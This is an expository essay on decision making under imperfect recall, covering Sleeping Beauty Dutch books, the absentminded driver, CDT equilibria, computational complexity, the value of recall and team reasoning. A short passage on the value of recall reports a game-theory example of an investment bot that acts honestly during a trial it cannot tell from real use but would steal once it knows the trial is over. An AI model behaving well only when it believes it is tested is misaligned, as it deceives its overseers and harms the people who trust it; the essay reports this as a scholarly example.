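In Joseph Halpern's apparent Dutch book against thirders, Beauty is offered a bet on Sunday that wins $16 after heads and loses $14 after tails, and a second bet on Monday that loses $19 after heads and wins $11 after tails. The first bet is worth $1 to her. On Monday, not knowing what day it is, she values the second at 2/3 × 11 − 1/3 × 19 = $1. If she takes both, she loses $3 either way. Briggs, following Hitchcock, asks what the bookie does on Tuesday. If he offers the second bet then too, Beauty wins it twice after tails and comes out $8 ahead. If he offers it only on Monday and she knows this, she learns from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in heads rises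 to 1/2, the bet is now worth −$4 to her, and she turns it down. The bookie can guarantee her a loss only if she is mistaken about when he will make the offer, and an agent with perfectly good credences can lose money through such a mistake.

From his result about additive games, Conitzer derives a general guarantee. A causal thirder is safe from any Dutch book that meets these conditions:

- She knows from the start which bets she will face in each situation, and she does not forget this.
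- Her bets change neither her later awakenings nor the outcomes of other bets.
- Awakenings that she cannot tell apart come with the same bet.

Under the first and last conditions, the bets form a game whose rules she knows, with any Sunday bet as an extra opening round. The middle condition makes the game additive, so she gets the highest *ex ante* expected payoff available. Declining every bet would give her zero, so she will not follow a policy that is certain to lose money.

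Briggs proves a similar guarantee in a different way, by comparing the thirder with an imaginary bettor who bets only once in each world, for stakes scaled up by the expected number of awakenings. Earlier results already establish the guarantee for such a bettor. The proof assumes that Beauty bets the same way at indistinguishable awakenings, that her accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin, and that a bet has no effects beyond its stated payoff.

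Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, thought there were serious reasons to worry about Hitchcock's betting argument, and offered a different Dutch book. It works against halfers who, like Lewis, raise their credence in heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. The bookie sells such a halfer one bet on Sunday, when her credence in heads is 1/2, and another once she knows that it is Monday. She takes the second bet at most once, so repeated betting does not distort the result.

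Halfers who stay at 1/2 on learning that it is Monday escape this. The LessWrong post *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers* gives a Dutch book against them with no bet before the first awakening. At each awakening, Beauty is offered a bet that wins $10 after heads and loses $8 after tails. On Monday, the experimenters then tell her the day and offer her another bet that loses $11 after heads and wins $15 after tails. A causal halfer who gives heads 1/2 throughout accepts every bet. After heads she gets 10 − 11 = −$1, and after tails she gets −8 + 15 − 8 = −$1.

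A halfer who follows EDT is still vulnerable to Draper and Pust's Dutch book, because once she knows that it is Monday, she has no other awakening at which she makes the same bet. She avoids Hitchcock's book and the LessWrong one, since she declines the bet offered at each awakening. But EDT leads to mistakes in other additive games, and Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a Dutch book that works against EDT followers whether they are halfers or thirders.

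### Games outside the definition

CDT can also do well in games that aren't additive. Suppose Beauty wakes three times and receives $0, $100, $250 or $450 for zero, one, two or three presses of Right. The presses interact, since each one is worth more than the last, but pressing Right always increases the total. If Beauty follows CDT, she therefore presses Right whatever she believes about the other days, and collects the full $450.

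*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives a more general explanation. It proves that the policies a causal thirder would not want to depart from are exactly those that meet the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for maximising *ex ante* payoff. These are the standard slope conditions that any constrained maximum must meet. A poor policy can also meet them if the payoff rises, falls and rises again as the policy changes. Additive payoffs rule this out by making the payoff linear in each choice probability, but a concave payoff would also rule it out.

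The condition about later awakenings is harder to relax. If Beauty's choices can affect what she knows later, a choice may be valuable mainly for the information it brings, and Conitzer warns that these indirect values need not be additive even when the direct payments are. Three Awakenings can be rebuilt to show this. The three presses now pay nothing, but on Thursday Beauty wakes once more, knows that it is Thursday, and wins $300 if she can name a ten-digit number that the experimenters drew at random. They show her the number with probability 2/3 if she never pressed Right, 1 if she pressed it once, 0 if twice, and 1/3 if three times. Only Thursday's answer is paid, so the payoff formula is additive. But her expected winnings are almost exactly the familiar $200, $300, $0 and $100. If she assumes that her other two presses match each other, she will press Right all three times, which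 gives her a 1/3 chance of seeing the number instead of the 2/3 chance she would have if she never pressed Right.

The guarantee against Dutch books also covers only additive games. Korzukhin presents a Dutch book against causal thirders and combines it with Hitchcock's to argue that CDT fails whichever way one answers the Sleeping Beauty problem. The LessWrong post replies that his game is not additive, so it doesn't contradict Conitzer's theorem. The post also sets a stricter standard for Dutch books, requiring that the agent's probabilities definitely favour the losing bets. Korzukhin's case doesn't meet this standard, since he allows that a Beauty who keeps reconsidering may settle on either rejecting or accepting the bets. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but a causal decision theorist who settles on accepting still takes a sure loss.

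The theorem also assumes that every chooser cares about the same total. This assumption fails in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where payoffs are also additive but each twin cares only about her own payoff.

### Is *ex ante* payoff the right test?

A halfer can accept every calculation above and still deny that it counts against her view. Bradley and Leitgeb (2006), in *When betting odds and credences come apart*, reject Hitchcock's assumption that Beauty's credences should match the odds at which she ought to bet. Their objection has some force, because Beauty makes the awakening bet twice after tails, so even if she thinks heads and tails equally likely, she has good reason to want better odds before betting against tails. Draper and Pust found the criticism unconvincing. Even if it is right, it gives a causal halfer only limited help. She would have to count the second bet when deciding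 about the first, and CDT does not allow this because her present choice does not cause the second bet.

The halfer can instead reject the standard. Conitzer imagines her arguing that, once awake, she should maximise expected payoff by her current beliefs, and that what would have looked best on Sunday no longer matters. For a causal thirder in an additive game, the same choices meet both standards, which he calls "a nice property". He expects a committed halfer to accept that the two can diverge rather than give up her other philosophical commitments. He also can't rule out that some other natural class of games would favour halfing, though he doubts it would be as well motivated as this one.

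Success can also be measured by how fast wealth grows, instead of by expected value. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) argues that Beauty should use the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that maximises this growth rate, and that doing so also makes her a thirder. But a halfer who doesn't accept payoffs as a test of belief has no more reason to accept growth rates as one.

Conitzer looks for a version of the problem in which good choices can't be separated from good beliefs. He imagines a myopic Beauty who gets her reward, perhaps some chocolate, immediately after each choice and cares only about the next few moments. If the game is additive, her other awakenings don't matter to her, so her choices should follow her beliefs directly. But we may learn nothing new from such a game. If she gets 3 chocolates for choosing Left after heads and 2 for choosing Right after tails, a myopic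 halfer chooses Left and a myopic thirder chooses Right. Neither cares about the total over all awakenings, so the total can't be used to show that one of them chose badly.

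## Randomised choice and policies that no single change improves

Beauty had only two fixed plans in Three Awakenings, and the better one was not stable. An agent that can toss a coin each time it chooses has many more policies, and some of them may be both good and stable. The standard example is Piccione and Rubinstein's absentminded driver.

### The absentminded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home along the highway. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. He knows that the two junctions will look the same to him and that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

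Suppose first that he cannot randomise. If he plans to exit, he leaves at the first junction and gets 0, whereas if he plans to continue, he reaches the motel and gets 1. He therefore plans to continue. When he reaches a junction, he reasons that his plan takes him past both, so he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2 and continuing is worth 1, so he now wants to exit.

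Piccione and Rubinstein find this paradoxical because nothing has happened to justify the change of mind. His preferences haven't changed, and he already knew in the bar that he would come to a junction. One sensible principle is to keep to the best plan unless he learns something or his tastes change. Another is to do whatever has the highest expected payoff given his beliefs, which means exiting. But if he infers that he would also have exited at any earlier junction, he must be at the first one, where he should continue. His reasoning therefore becomes circular.

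Like the patient at the medicine cabinet, the driver has no stable fixed plan. He can do better by randomising. Let p be the probability that he continues at a junction, with a fresh random draw each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his *ex ante* expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. Continuing with probability 2/3 is worth 4/3, more than either fixed plan. Even deciding by a fair coin flip is worth 1.25 to him.

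He has to toss the coin at the junctions. Tossing it in the bar to choose between the two fixed plans would only average their payoffs of 0 and 1. Isbell showed in 1957 that this advantage of randomising depends on absentmindedness. An agent that never meets the same information set twice in one run always has a fixed plan that is at least as good as any random one.

### Changing only the present choice

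Randomising does not remove the conflict if the driver, once at a junction, can reset p for the rest of the trip. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that he cannot. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, quote them as holding that the driver "can determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection". He knows that he will reason the same way at both junctions, but when he weighs his present choice he has to treat the other one as given, as CDT also requires.

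Suppose his policy is to continue with probability p. He reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on a fraction p of trips. Thirding therefore gives the first junction a weight of 1/(1 + p) and the second a weight of p/(1 + p).

- At the first junction, exiting pays 0. Continuing takes him to the second, where he continues with probability p, so it is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p.
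- At the second junction, exiting pays 4 and continuing pays 1, so continuing costs him 3.

His expected gain from continuing instead of exiting is therefore

[(4 − 3p) − 3p] / (1 + p) = (4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The numerator is the slope of his *ex ante* payoff. The denominator is the expected number of junctions per trip, which is always positive, so the gain has the same sign as the slope. At p = 2/3 the gain is zero, so he has no reason to depart from the plan he made in the bar. He is then 3/5 confident that he is at the first junction, and exiting and continuing are each worth 8/5 to him.

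That figure of 8/5 is a little odd, since the same plan was worth only 4/3 in the bar. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that once the driver reached a junction, he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to abandon the trip, although he was certain to reach one and would have thought the offer fair beforehand. This happens because the thirder averages over junctions rather than trips, so trips that end at the first exit and pay nothing count for less, as they contain only one junction.

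A halfer who follows CDT would depart from the best plan, p = 2/3. Under that plan he would be 2/3 confident that he was at the first junction, and continuing would gain him 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3. The only p at which no single change would benefit him is about 0.74, where his *ex ante* payoff is about 1.316. This is only slightly less than the best plan's payoff, but the difference shows that the match between the driver's gain and the slope depends on thirding as well as on CDT.

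Piccione and Rubinstein were not convinced that Aumann, Hart and Perry's reading was the only correct one. Aumann, Hart and Perry had called it a "mysterious psychic process" for the driver to control what he does at the other junction. Piccione and Rubinstein asked what equally mysterious process would lead him to think of a change of mind as a single event, when he will face identical circumstances further on. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) avoids the question by having players commit to whole strategies before the game starts.

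Itzhak Gilboa went further than Aumann, Hart and Perry and replaced the driver with two separate agents, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. The only equilibrium in which both behave alike is the driver's best plan. But the game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which the driver cannot achieve because he can't tell which agent he is.

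Even if one accepts the single-change reading, it supports the driver's plan only weakly. At p = 2/3 he is indifferent between exiting and continuing. CDT therefore permits him to follow the plan, but it also permits him to exit, and if he did so at every junction he would get 0. The plan is stable, but if he strays, CDT gives him a reason to return to it only when straying changes what he expects to do at the other junction. For example, if he starts to believe that he usually exits, p falls below 2/3 and continuing becomes the better choice.

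### Why the best policy always passes the test

The driver's case is an instance of a general result. In any such game, the probability of a complete history is the product of the probabilities of the acts and chance events along it. The *ex ante* expected payoff is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by its history's payoff, so it is a polynomial in the choice probabilities.

Suppose that the driver changes his policy from p to p + ε. His expected payoff changes by

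(4 − 6p)ε − 3ε²

The term with ε is the sum of the effects of departing from the old policy at one junction while keeping to it at the other. The term with ε² is the additional effect of departing at both. When ε is small, the second term is negligible next to the first. So if a single changed choice had a positive expected gain, a small change of the whole policy would have one too. No change of policy can improve on an *ex ante* optimal policy, so it must be a CDT equilibrium. Piccione and Rubinstein proved this for every finite decision problem with imperfect recall, using the thirder's beliefs.

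The converse fails because the test only looks at the first term. This is why the CDT equilibria, with thirding, coincide with the points that meet the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions mentioned earlier. For a single probability p, these conditions are:

- if p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope is zero;
- if p = 0, the slope is not positive;
- if p = 1, the slope is not negative.

With more than two acts, all the acts a policy uses at an information set must have the same slope, and no unused act may have a higher one. These are first-order conditions because they depend only on the slope, not on how the curve bends. A peak that is lower than another peak meets them, and the bottom of a valley sometimes does too.

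In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) describe a variant of the driver's problem that shows how bad such a point can be. A policeman is chasing the driver, who gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if he catches her. He can wait at the first exit or further along the highway, and a camera at the second exit ensures that she never escapes there. If he is certain to wait at the first exit, she escapes only by continuing twice, which happens with probability p², so her best policy is to continue every time.

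Yet exiting every time is also a CDT equilibrium. If this is her policy, she knows that any junction she reaches is the first. Continuing just once would take her to the second exit, where she would leave the highway in front of the camera. She gains nothing by continuing, so she exits and the policeman catches her. The slope of p² is 2p, which is zero at p = 0, even though p = 0 is her worst policy.

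When the policeman chooses where to wait, the game has no Nash equilibrium, which would be a pair of policies where neither player gains by switching. Whatever he does, one of the driver's fixed plans is better than any random policy, but he can always catch her if he knows which fixed plan she follows. Lambert and colleagues proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if each player considers changing only a single choice. This guarantee is useful, but the driver who always exits shows that it holds partly because this test is easy to pass.

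Additive payoffs rule out bad equilibria because they make the curve for each information set a straight line whose slope does not depend on the agent's other choices. If the slope is positive, only p = 1 meets the KKT conditions, and if it is negative, only p = 0 does. If it is zero, every p is equally good.

This requires that the payoff contain no products of choice probabilities. Being linear in each probability separately is not enough. In the earlier game with L or R followed by l or r, let a be the probability of R and b the probability of r. The expected payoff is 2ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which is linear in a for any fixed b, yet L followed by l is stable and yields only 1. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that the 2 in a game of this kind can be replaced with an arbitrarily large number. The bad equilibrium still yields 1, so an equilibrium can fall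 arbitrarily far short of the best policy.

### Three Awakenings with a random button

Suppose now that Beauty can randomise in Three Awakenings, where she gets $200, $300, $0 or $100 for zero, one, two or three presses of Right. Let p be the probability that she presses Right at each awakening, independently of the others. Her *ex ante* expected payment is

200(1 − p)³ + 900p(1 − p)² + 100p³ = 200 + 300p − 1200p² + 800p³

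To find the CDT equilibria, consider a single press. As before, pressing Right gains $100 if the other two presses match and loses $300 if they differ, so the expected gain is

100(1 − p)² − 300 × 2p(1 − p) + 100p² = 100(8p² − 8p + 1)

dollars. This is one-third of the slope of her *ex ante* payment, because she makes three presses. It is zero at p ≈ 0.146 and p ≈ 0.854. At p = 1 it is $100, so always pressing Right also passes the test.

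| Probability of Right | Expected payment | Gain from pressing Right | CDT equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | $100 | No |
| 0.146 | $220.71 | $0 | Yes |
| 0.854 | $79.29 | $0 | Yes |
| 1 | $100 | $100 | Yes |

The best policy is to press Right about one time in seven. Beauty then sometimes collects the $300 that she could never get with a fixed plan, and she seldom presses Right twice. The equilibrium at 0.854 is the lowest point on the expected payoff curve, and always pressing Right is a small local maximum at its end.

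With fixed plans, the better plan was unstable. When Beauty can randomise, the best policy is stable and better than always Left, but two bad policies are stable as well. CDT no longer leads her away from the best policy if she is already following it, but it gives her no reason to prefer that policy to the others, because she compares single presses rather than whole policies.

Her argument for always pressing Right also loses its main premise, Consistency in Other Rounds. If she randomises independently, her other two presses differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which can be as high as 1/2. That probability is below the earlier threshold of 1/4 only when p is below 0.146 or above 0.854. So whether she should press Right depends on how she thinks she behaves at the other awakenings.

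### Deliberation from different starting points

Beauty might try to find the best policy by deliberating carefully. Suppose she starts with an estimate of p, calculates the gain from pressing Right, and adjusts p slightly in the direction of the gain. She does not think her present press influences the others, but she knows she deliberates the same way at every awakening, so she applies the revised p to all three presses and recalculates.

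The following figures are calculated from the definitions above, assuming that p changes by 0.01 for every $10 of expected gain or loss and stays between 0 and 1.

| Starting p | After one step | After two | After three | Where it ends | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.146 | $220.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.146 | $220.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.146 | $220.71 |
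| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 | $100 |

Small steps take Beauty to the best policy from any starting point below the bad equilibrium at 0.854, and to always pressing Right from any point above it. If she picks her starting point at random between 0 and 1, she reaches the best policy about 85 per cent of the time. If she starts out convinced that she nearly always presses Right, she ends up always pressing it.

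The size of the steps matters too. Suppose she switches at once to whichever button looks better. Starting from p = 0.5, she calculates that Right would lose her $100, so she switches to always Left. But if her other presses are Left, Right gains her $100, so she switches to always Right. Right still gains her $100 there, so she stays. An agent who deliberates this way ends up with $100 from every starting point except the two where she is indifferent.

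CDT recommends an act given an agent's beliefs about her other presses, but it doesn't specify her initial beliefs or how quickly she should revise them. The difference between $220.71 and $100 therefore depends on these details. A causal decision theorist could add a rule for deliberation that works well in this game, but the rule would need its own justification. At the moment of choice, CDT does not count the fact that a rule leads to the policy with the highest *ex ante* payoff as a reason to follow it.

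### How hard it is to find a good policy

Beauty's game has only one probability to choose, so we can plot the payoff against it and read off the best policy. This is not feasible in larger games, because any polynomial in choice probabilities is the *ex ante* payoff of some game with imperfect recall, and maximising an arbitrary polynomial is known to be very hard.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that deciding whether an imperfect-recall game has a policy worth at least a given amount is NP-hard. An efficient method for this problem would also give efficient methods for a large class of problems for which none is known. The problem is NP-hard even for games with a single information set and at most three moves in a row. With perfect recall, a computer can find the best policy in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the game.

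Finding some CDT equilibrium is easier, though not always easy. When very high precision is required, the problem is complete for the class CLS ("continuous local search"). This means roughly that it is as hard as any problem one can solve by moving downhill or uphill on a smooth surface until no direction leads further. Tewolde and colleagues add that an efficient method exists for more modest precision. Checking whether a given policy is a CDT equilibrium is also easy, because one only has to try each fixed act once at each information set.

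Deciding whether a game has a CDT equilibrium worth at least a given amount is still NP-hard, however, because the best equilibrium is also the best policy. An agent can settle for a policy that no single change improves, but it cannot in general efficiently determine whether that policy is a good one.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* tested how much this matters in practice on 61 computer-generated problems of three types. In simulation problems, an agent cannot tell whether it is acting in a test or in the real world, and bad behaviour in a test ends the game. In detection problems, an agent searches a network for suitable candidates but must forget the unsuitable ones, like a Battleship player who remembers hits and forgets misses. The remaining problems are random decision trees with payoffs between 0 and 1. The largest problems have many millions of decision points and outcomes.

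The paper compares eight methods. One is Gurobi, a commercial program that is guaranteed to find the best policy if it finishes. The other seven look only for CDT equilibria. Three of them are versions of gradient descent, which adjusts a policy in small steps along the slope, as Beauty did. The other four are versions of regret matching, which keeps a running total of how much better each act would have done and chooses acts in proportion to these totals. The researchers ran each of the seven from 12 random starting policies and reported the median result. The time limit was usually four hours, but twelve for a few of the largest problems.

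Gurobi finished on only 17 of the 61 problems. Basic gradient descent converged on 44 and matched the best value found by any method on 27. Basic regret matching matched the best value on 43, and one of its variants did so on 45. Methods that look for the same kind of equilibrium can therefore find equilibria of different quality.

In the problems that the paper reports individually, whenever Gurobi finished its search and so established the best possible value, the other methods had found a policy worth the same. This suggests that bad equilibria are not always a practical threat. But Gurobi finished only on small problems, and on some of the random trees the other methods did worse than Gurobi. In one tree, Gurobi found a policy worth 1.00, the highest value possible, without finishing its search, while the other methods reached between 0.92 and 0.95. In another, Gurobi reached 0.69, regret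 matching 0.65 and basic gradient descent only 0.55, though some of these runs had not fully converged. The paper also constructs a problem in which the gradient descent methods and regret matching all converge to an equilibrium arbitrarily far below the best policy.

A forgetful agent may also have a worse starting policy than a random one. An agent with a settled habit starts deliberating from that habit, and if the habit is a bad equilibrium, neither method will move the agent away from it.

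### The value of recall

Some of what a forgetful agent loses is not due to bad equilibria. Even the best policy in Three Awakenings is worth only $220.71, although one of the possible payments is $300. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measure this kind of loss by the value of recall, which is the payoff an agent would get if it remembered everything it had once known, divided by the payoff it gets without this memory. They restore only what the agent has forgotten, so it does not learn, for example, the result of a coin toss it never saw.

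If Beauty remembered her earlier presses, she could guarantee herself $300 by pressing Right on Monday and Left on the other two days. The value of recall under optimal play, calculated from its definition, is therefore 300/220.71, or about 1.36, in Three Awakenings and 4/(4/3), or 3, for the driver.

For a single agent that always follows its best policy, the value of recall is never below 1, since an agent with a good memory can always ignore what it remembers. Berker and colleagues show that if the game also has no chance events, any value above 1 must come from absentmindedness, and they give an upper limit for it. For each complete sequence of acts, they multiply what the sequence pays by the highest probability with which a forgetful agent can produce it. The upper limit is the highest payment in the game divided by the largest of these products. Beauty can produce "Right once, then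 Left twice" with probability at most 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, but she can make "Left three times" certain by always pressing Left. That sequence pays $200 and gives the largest product, so the value of recall is at most 300/200 = 1.5.

The ratio can be very large. Suppose an agent gets 1 only if it chooses L in the first half of n rounds and R in the second half, and gets 0 as soon as it makes a mistake. With memory, it succeeds every time. Without memory, its best policy is to toss a fair coin in each round, so the value of recall is 2ⁿ, which is more than 1,000 for ten rounds.

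Because the measure is a ratio, it depends on where the zero point for payoffs is set. If the experimenters paid Beauty an extra $1,000 for taking part, the value of recall would fall from 1.36 to about 1.06, though memory would still be worth $79.29 to her. The ratio is most informative when zero has a natural meaning or when the games being compared have similar payoffs.

Memory does not rule out bad CDT equilibria either, at least under the plain definition. Suppose that Beauty remembers everything and her policy is to press Right whatever has happened. She leaves with $100. If she changed any one press to Left, she would have two Rights and get nothing, so no single change improves the policy. It counts as an equilibrium because the definition covers only the situations that she actually reaches. If she had pressed Left on Monday and Right on Tuesday, pressing Right on Wednesday would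 be foolish, but she never gets into that situation. Berker and colleagues discuss a similar example in which gaining memory creates a bad equilibrium. They recommend a stricter definition that also covers situations the agent could have reached by small random errors. With perfect recall and a single agent, only optimal policies satisfy it.

When other people are involved, memory can harm even an agent that uses it well. In another example from Berker and colleagues, an investor, Alice, can try out an investment bot before she trusts it with her money. If the bot cannot tell the trial from a real investment, it behaves honestly in both, because cheating would probably get it caught during the trial. Alice can therefore trust it, and both profit. If the bot can remember whether the trial is over, it will behave honestly until it has her money and then steal it. Alice foresees this and doesn't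 invest, so both are worse off.

Wittbrodt (2026), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, finds a similar advantage in negotiations with a deadline. A proposer makes an offer in each period, and the responder cannot tell how many periods remain. The responder treats its own later replies as fixed, as Aumann, Hart and Perry recommended for the driver. With perfect recall, it would accept the proposer's preferred terms at once, because it would know that it would accept them in the last period. A responder that doesn't know when the last period has come can credibly refuse, and the proposer may then offer better terms to save the deal. In one equilibrium, the proposer holds out until the last period and then gives way only some of the time, so the deal sometimes falls through.

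## Simultaneous choices by copies, twins and team members

Even an agent with a perfect memory can be unable to coordinate if its choice must match those of other people who are acting at the same time and cannot communicate with it. When they all want the same thing, Isbell's comparison between a scattered organisation and a forgetful individual applies to them. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* likewise models a team with limited communication as a single forgetful "meta-player".

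### The High-Low game

Two people in separate rooms each choose High or Low. Each gets 10 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ.

Let q be the first player's probability that the second chooses High. Her expected payoff is 10q from High and 1 − q from Low, so CDT recommends High if q is above 1/11 and Low if q is below 1/11. If two causal decision theorists each think the other's probability of choosing High is below 1/11, both will choose Low and get 1 each. Each correctly expected the other to choose Low, and neither has reason to regret her choice, since choosing High alone would have given her 0.

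If the players can randomise, there is another stable combination, in which each chooses High with probability 1/11. Each is then indifferent between the options. Their expected payoff is 10 × 1/121 + 1 × 100/121, or about 0.91, which is even less than they get when both choose Low.

Gold and Sugden (2007) report in *Theories of Team Agency* that the overwhelming majority of people choose High in experiments with this game, even when the options have neutral labels. But they argue that standard game theory can't explain why High is the rational choice. If the players know only the payoffs and that both of them are rational, each has a reason to choose either option only if she has a reason to expect the other player to choose the same one, and his reasons depend in turn on what he expects from her.

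One argument for High is that a player with no evidence should give High and Low a probability of 1/2 each, which makes High worth 5 and Low worth 1/2. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, call this argument fallacious, because the other player can follow it too and will then choose High for certain, which contradicts the initial 1/2. This contradiction seems fairly mild, since the corrected belief favours High even more strongly. The more serious weakness is that the result depends on the starting probability, as it did when Beauty deliberated about a random button. A player who starts by giving High a probability of 1/20 will choose Low by the same method, and CDT does not rule out that starting point.

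John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried adding an axiom to game theory that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone whenever there is one. They regarded it as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up because of Aumann's argument about the Stag Hunt. In Aumann's version, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt hare. If they split up, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter who intends to hunt hare still wants his companion to hunt stag, since he then gets 8 instead of 7. He would therefore promise to hunt stag whatever he intended, so his promise carries no information.

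The argument doesn't apply to the High-Low game, where a player who intended to choose Low would want the other to choose Low too, and so would have no motive to announce High. One phone call should therefore be enough for the players to coordinate. It should also be enough for the hunters if they cared about their joint catch, because a hunter set on hare would then want his companion to hunt hare too, for a total of 14 instead of 8.

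### Team reasoning

Without a phone, the players need some other way to reach High. Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people can reason as members of a team, by asking "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". Gold and Sugden set this out as an argument that each member can go through alone:

- It is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it, meaning that she thinks of it as a single agent.
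- It is common knowledge that every member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
- It is common knowledge that one combination of acts is the best for this purpose.
- Therefore I should do my part in that combination.

In the High-Low game, the best combination is for both players to choose High. A team reasoner chooses High without first estimating what the other player will do, so she avoids the circularity of each player's choice depending on a prediction of the other's.

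The obvious objection is that she has changed the question, because she controls only her own choice and nobody controls the pair. Ken Binmore made a related objection to using team reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which he called "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". In his view, the payoffs already include everything a player cares about, so a player who cooperates must have had payoffs different from those stated. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs represent what each player wants to achieve *as an individual agent*, and that Binmore assumes only individuals can be agents. They think individual and team reasoning are both valid, but that nobody can use both at once, because their premises conflict about who the agent is.

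This reply doesn't explain why a player should think of herself as part of a team. Bacharach treats this as a matter of psychology, and says some games prompt people to think as "we" more reliably than others. Sugden thinks that people may choose to reason as a team when they can all benefit, but that rationality doesn't require it. Susan Hurley hoped that a theory of rational choice would determine which unit of agency to adopt. Gold and Colman see large and probably insuperable problems with this project, and expect any obligation to identify with a group to come from morality. So team reasoning doesn't prove that a causal decision theorist is irrational if she keeps asking what *she* should do.

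It is also unclear how a team reasoner knows that the other player is one too. The philosopher Roth argues that if team reasoning is to differ fundamentally from individual reasoning, this belief must be rational without being based on evidence, though rational beliefs usually are based on evidence. If the team reasoner has evidence for it, a causal decision theorist with the same evidence would expect the other player to choose High and would choose High herself.

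Bacharach allowed for doubt about the other player. Suppose that each player independently has a probability w of being a team reasoner, and, for illustration, that anyone who isn't one chooses Low. If team reasoners choose High, the expected payoff to each player is

10w² + (1 − w)²

which is more than 1 only if w is above 2/11. Below that, team reasoners choose Low as well. Their advantage over a pair of causal decision theorists is therefore greatest when they can take one another for granted.

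### When a team's stable rule is also its best

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied a more general version of this problem. Their theory of teams, which Marschak began in the 1950s, concerns organisations whose members share a goal but have different information. Each member follows a rule that specifies an act for each thing she might observe. Team theorists call the members' combined rule "person-by-person optimal" if no member can raise the team's expected payoff by changing only her own part. When each member acts once, a person-by-person optimal rule is the same as a CDT equilibrium. Choosing Low in both rooms is person-by-person optimal, although it is not the best rule for the team.

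Radner proved in 1962 that in a large class of teams, a person-by-person optimal rule *is* the best rule. Apart from some technical requirements, he assumed that

- what each member observes does not depend on what the others do;
- the payoff is concave in all the members' choices taken together, so that a choice halfway between two combinations pays at least the average of the two;
- the payoff changes smoothly as the choices change.

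For example, suppose that customers of a firm's northern branch want it to open at 6 o'clock, and customers of its southern branch want it to open at 12. The firm loses the square of the difference between each branch's opening time and the time its customers prefer, plus the square of the difference between the two opening times. Each manager does best to open halfway between the time her own customers prefer and the time the other branch opens. The only pair of times at which both managers do this is 8 and 10. The loss is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, the lowest possible. If the managers know each other to be rational, they can work this out separately, since no worse pair is stable.

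The conditions are easy to violate. Suppose two people lift a table by its ends, and their payoff is the height of the lower end. If they hold both ends at 30 centimetres, neither can increase the payoff by moving alone, although raising both ends to 80 would increase it. This payoff is concave but has a kink where the two heights are equal, so it isn't smooth.

When players can randomise, the payoff in the High-Low game is smooth but not concave. The payoff is 1 if both choose Low, 10 if both choose High, and 0 if their choices differ. The average of the payoffs for both choosing Low and both choosing High is 5.5, but the policy halfway between them, where each player tosses a fair coin, has an expected payoff of only 2.75.

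Additive payoffs meet the last two conditions, and Conitzer's requirement that choices leave other awakenings unaffected replaces the first. Radner's result goes further in one respect, because the managers reach the best outcome even though the branches' choices interact.

### Psy-Kosh's donation problem

In some common-interest games, the worse policy also looks more attractive to anyone who has to carry it out. The LessWrong commenter Psy-Kosh devised an example without amnesia or copying, which the post *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates. Ten people want to raise as much money as possible for a charity. An experimenter puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks one of them at random to be a "decider", and if it lands tails, he picks nine. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but not how many others there are. Each decider then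 says "yea" or "nay", and the experimenter donates as follows.

| Coin | All deciders say yea | All deciders say nay | Deciders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, one decider | $100 | $700 | cannot happen |
| Tails, nine deciders | $1,000 | $700 | $0 |

If the ten people could agree on an answer beforehand, they would compare

- yea: 1/2 × $1,000 + 1/2 × $100 = $550
- nay: $700

and choose nay. But suppose that one of them then learns that she is a decider. This had a probability of 9/10 after tails and only 1/10 after heads, so she is now 90 per cent confident of tails. She recalculates:

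- yea: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910
- nay: $700

Now yea looks better. If every decider reasons this way, the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700.

Her 90 per cent is correct. Her $910 is also correct in the sense that, if everyone says yea, the donation averages $910 over the runs in which she is a decider. But she is a decider in only half of all runs. In the other half, the coin probably landed heads, and the same policy brings in an average of 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190. The average over all runs is therefore ($910 + $190) / 2 = $550.

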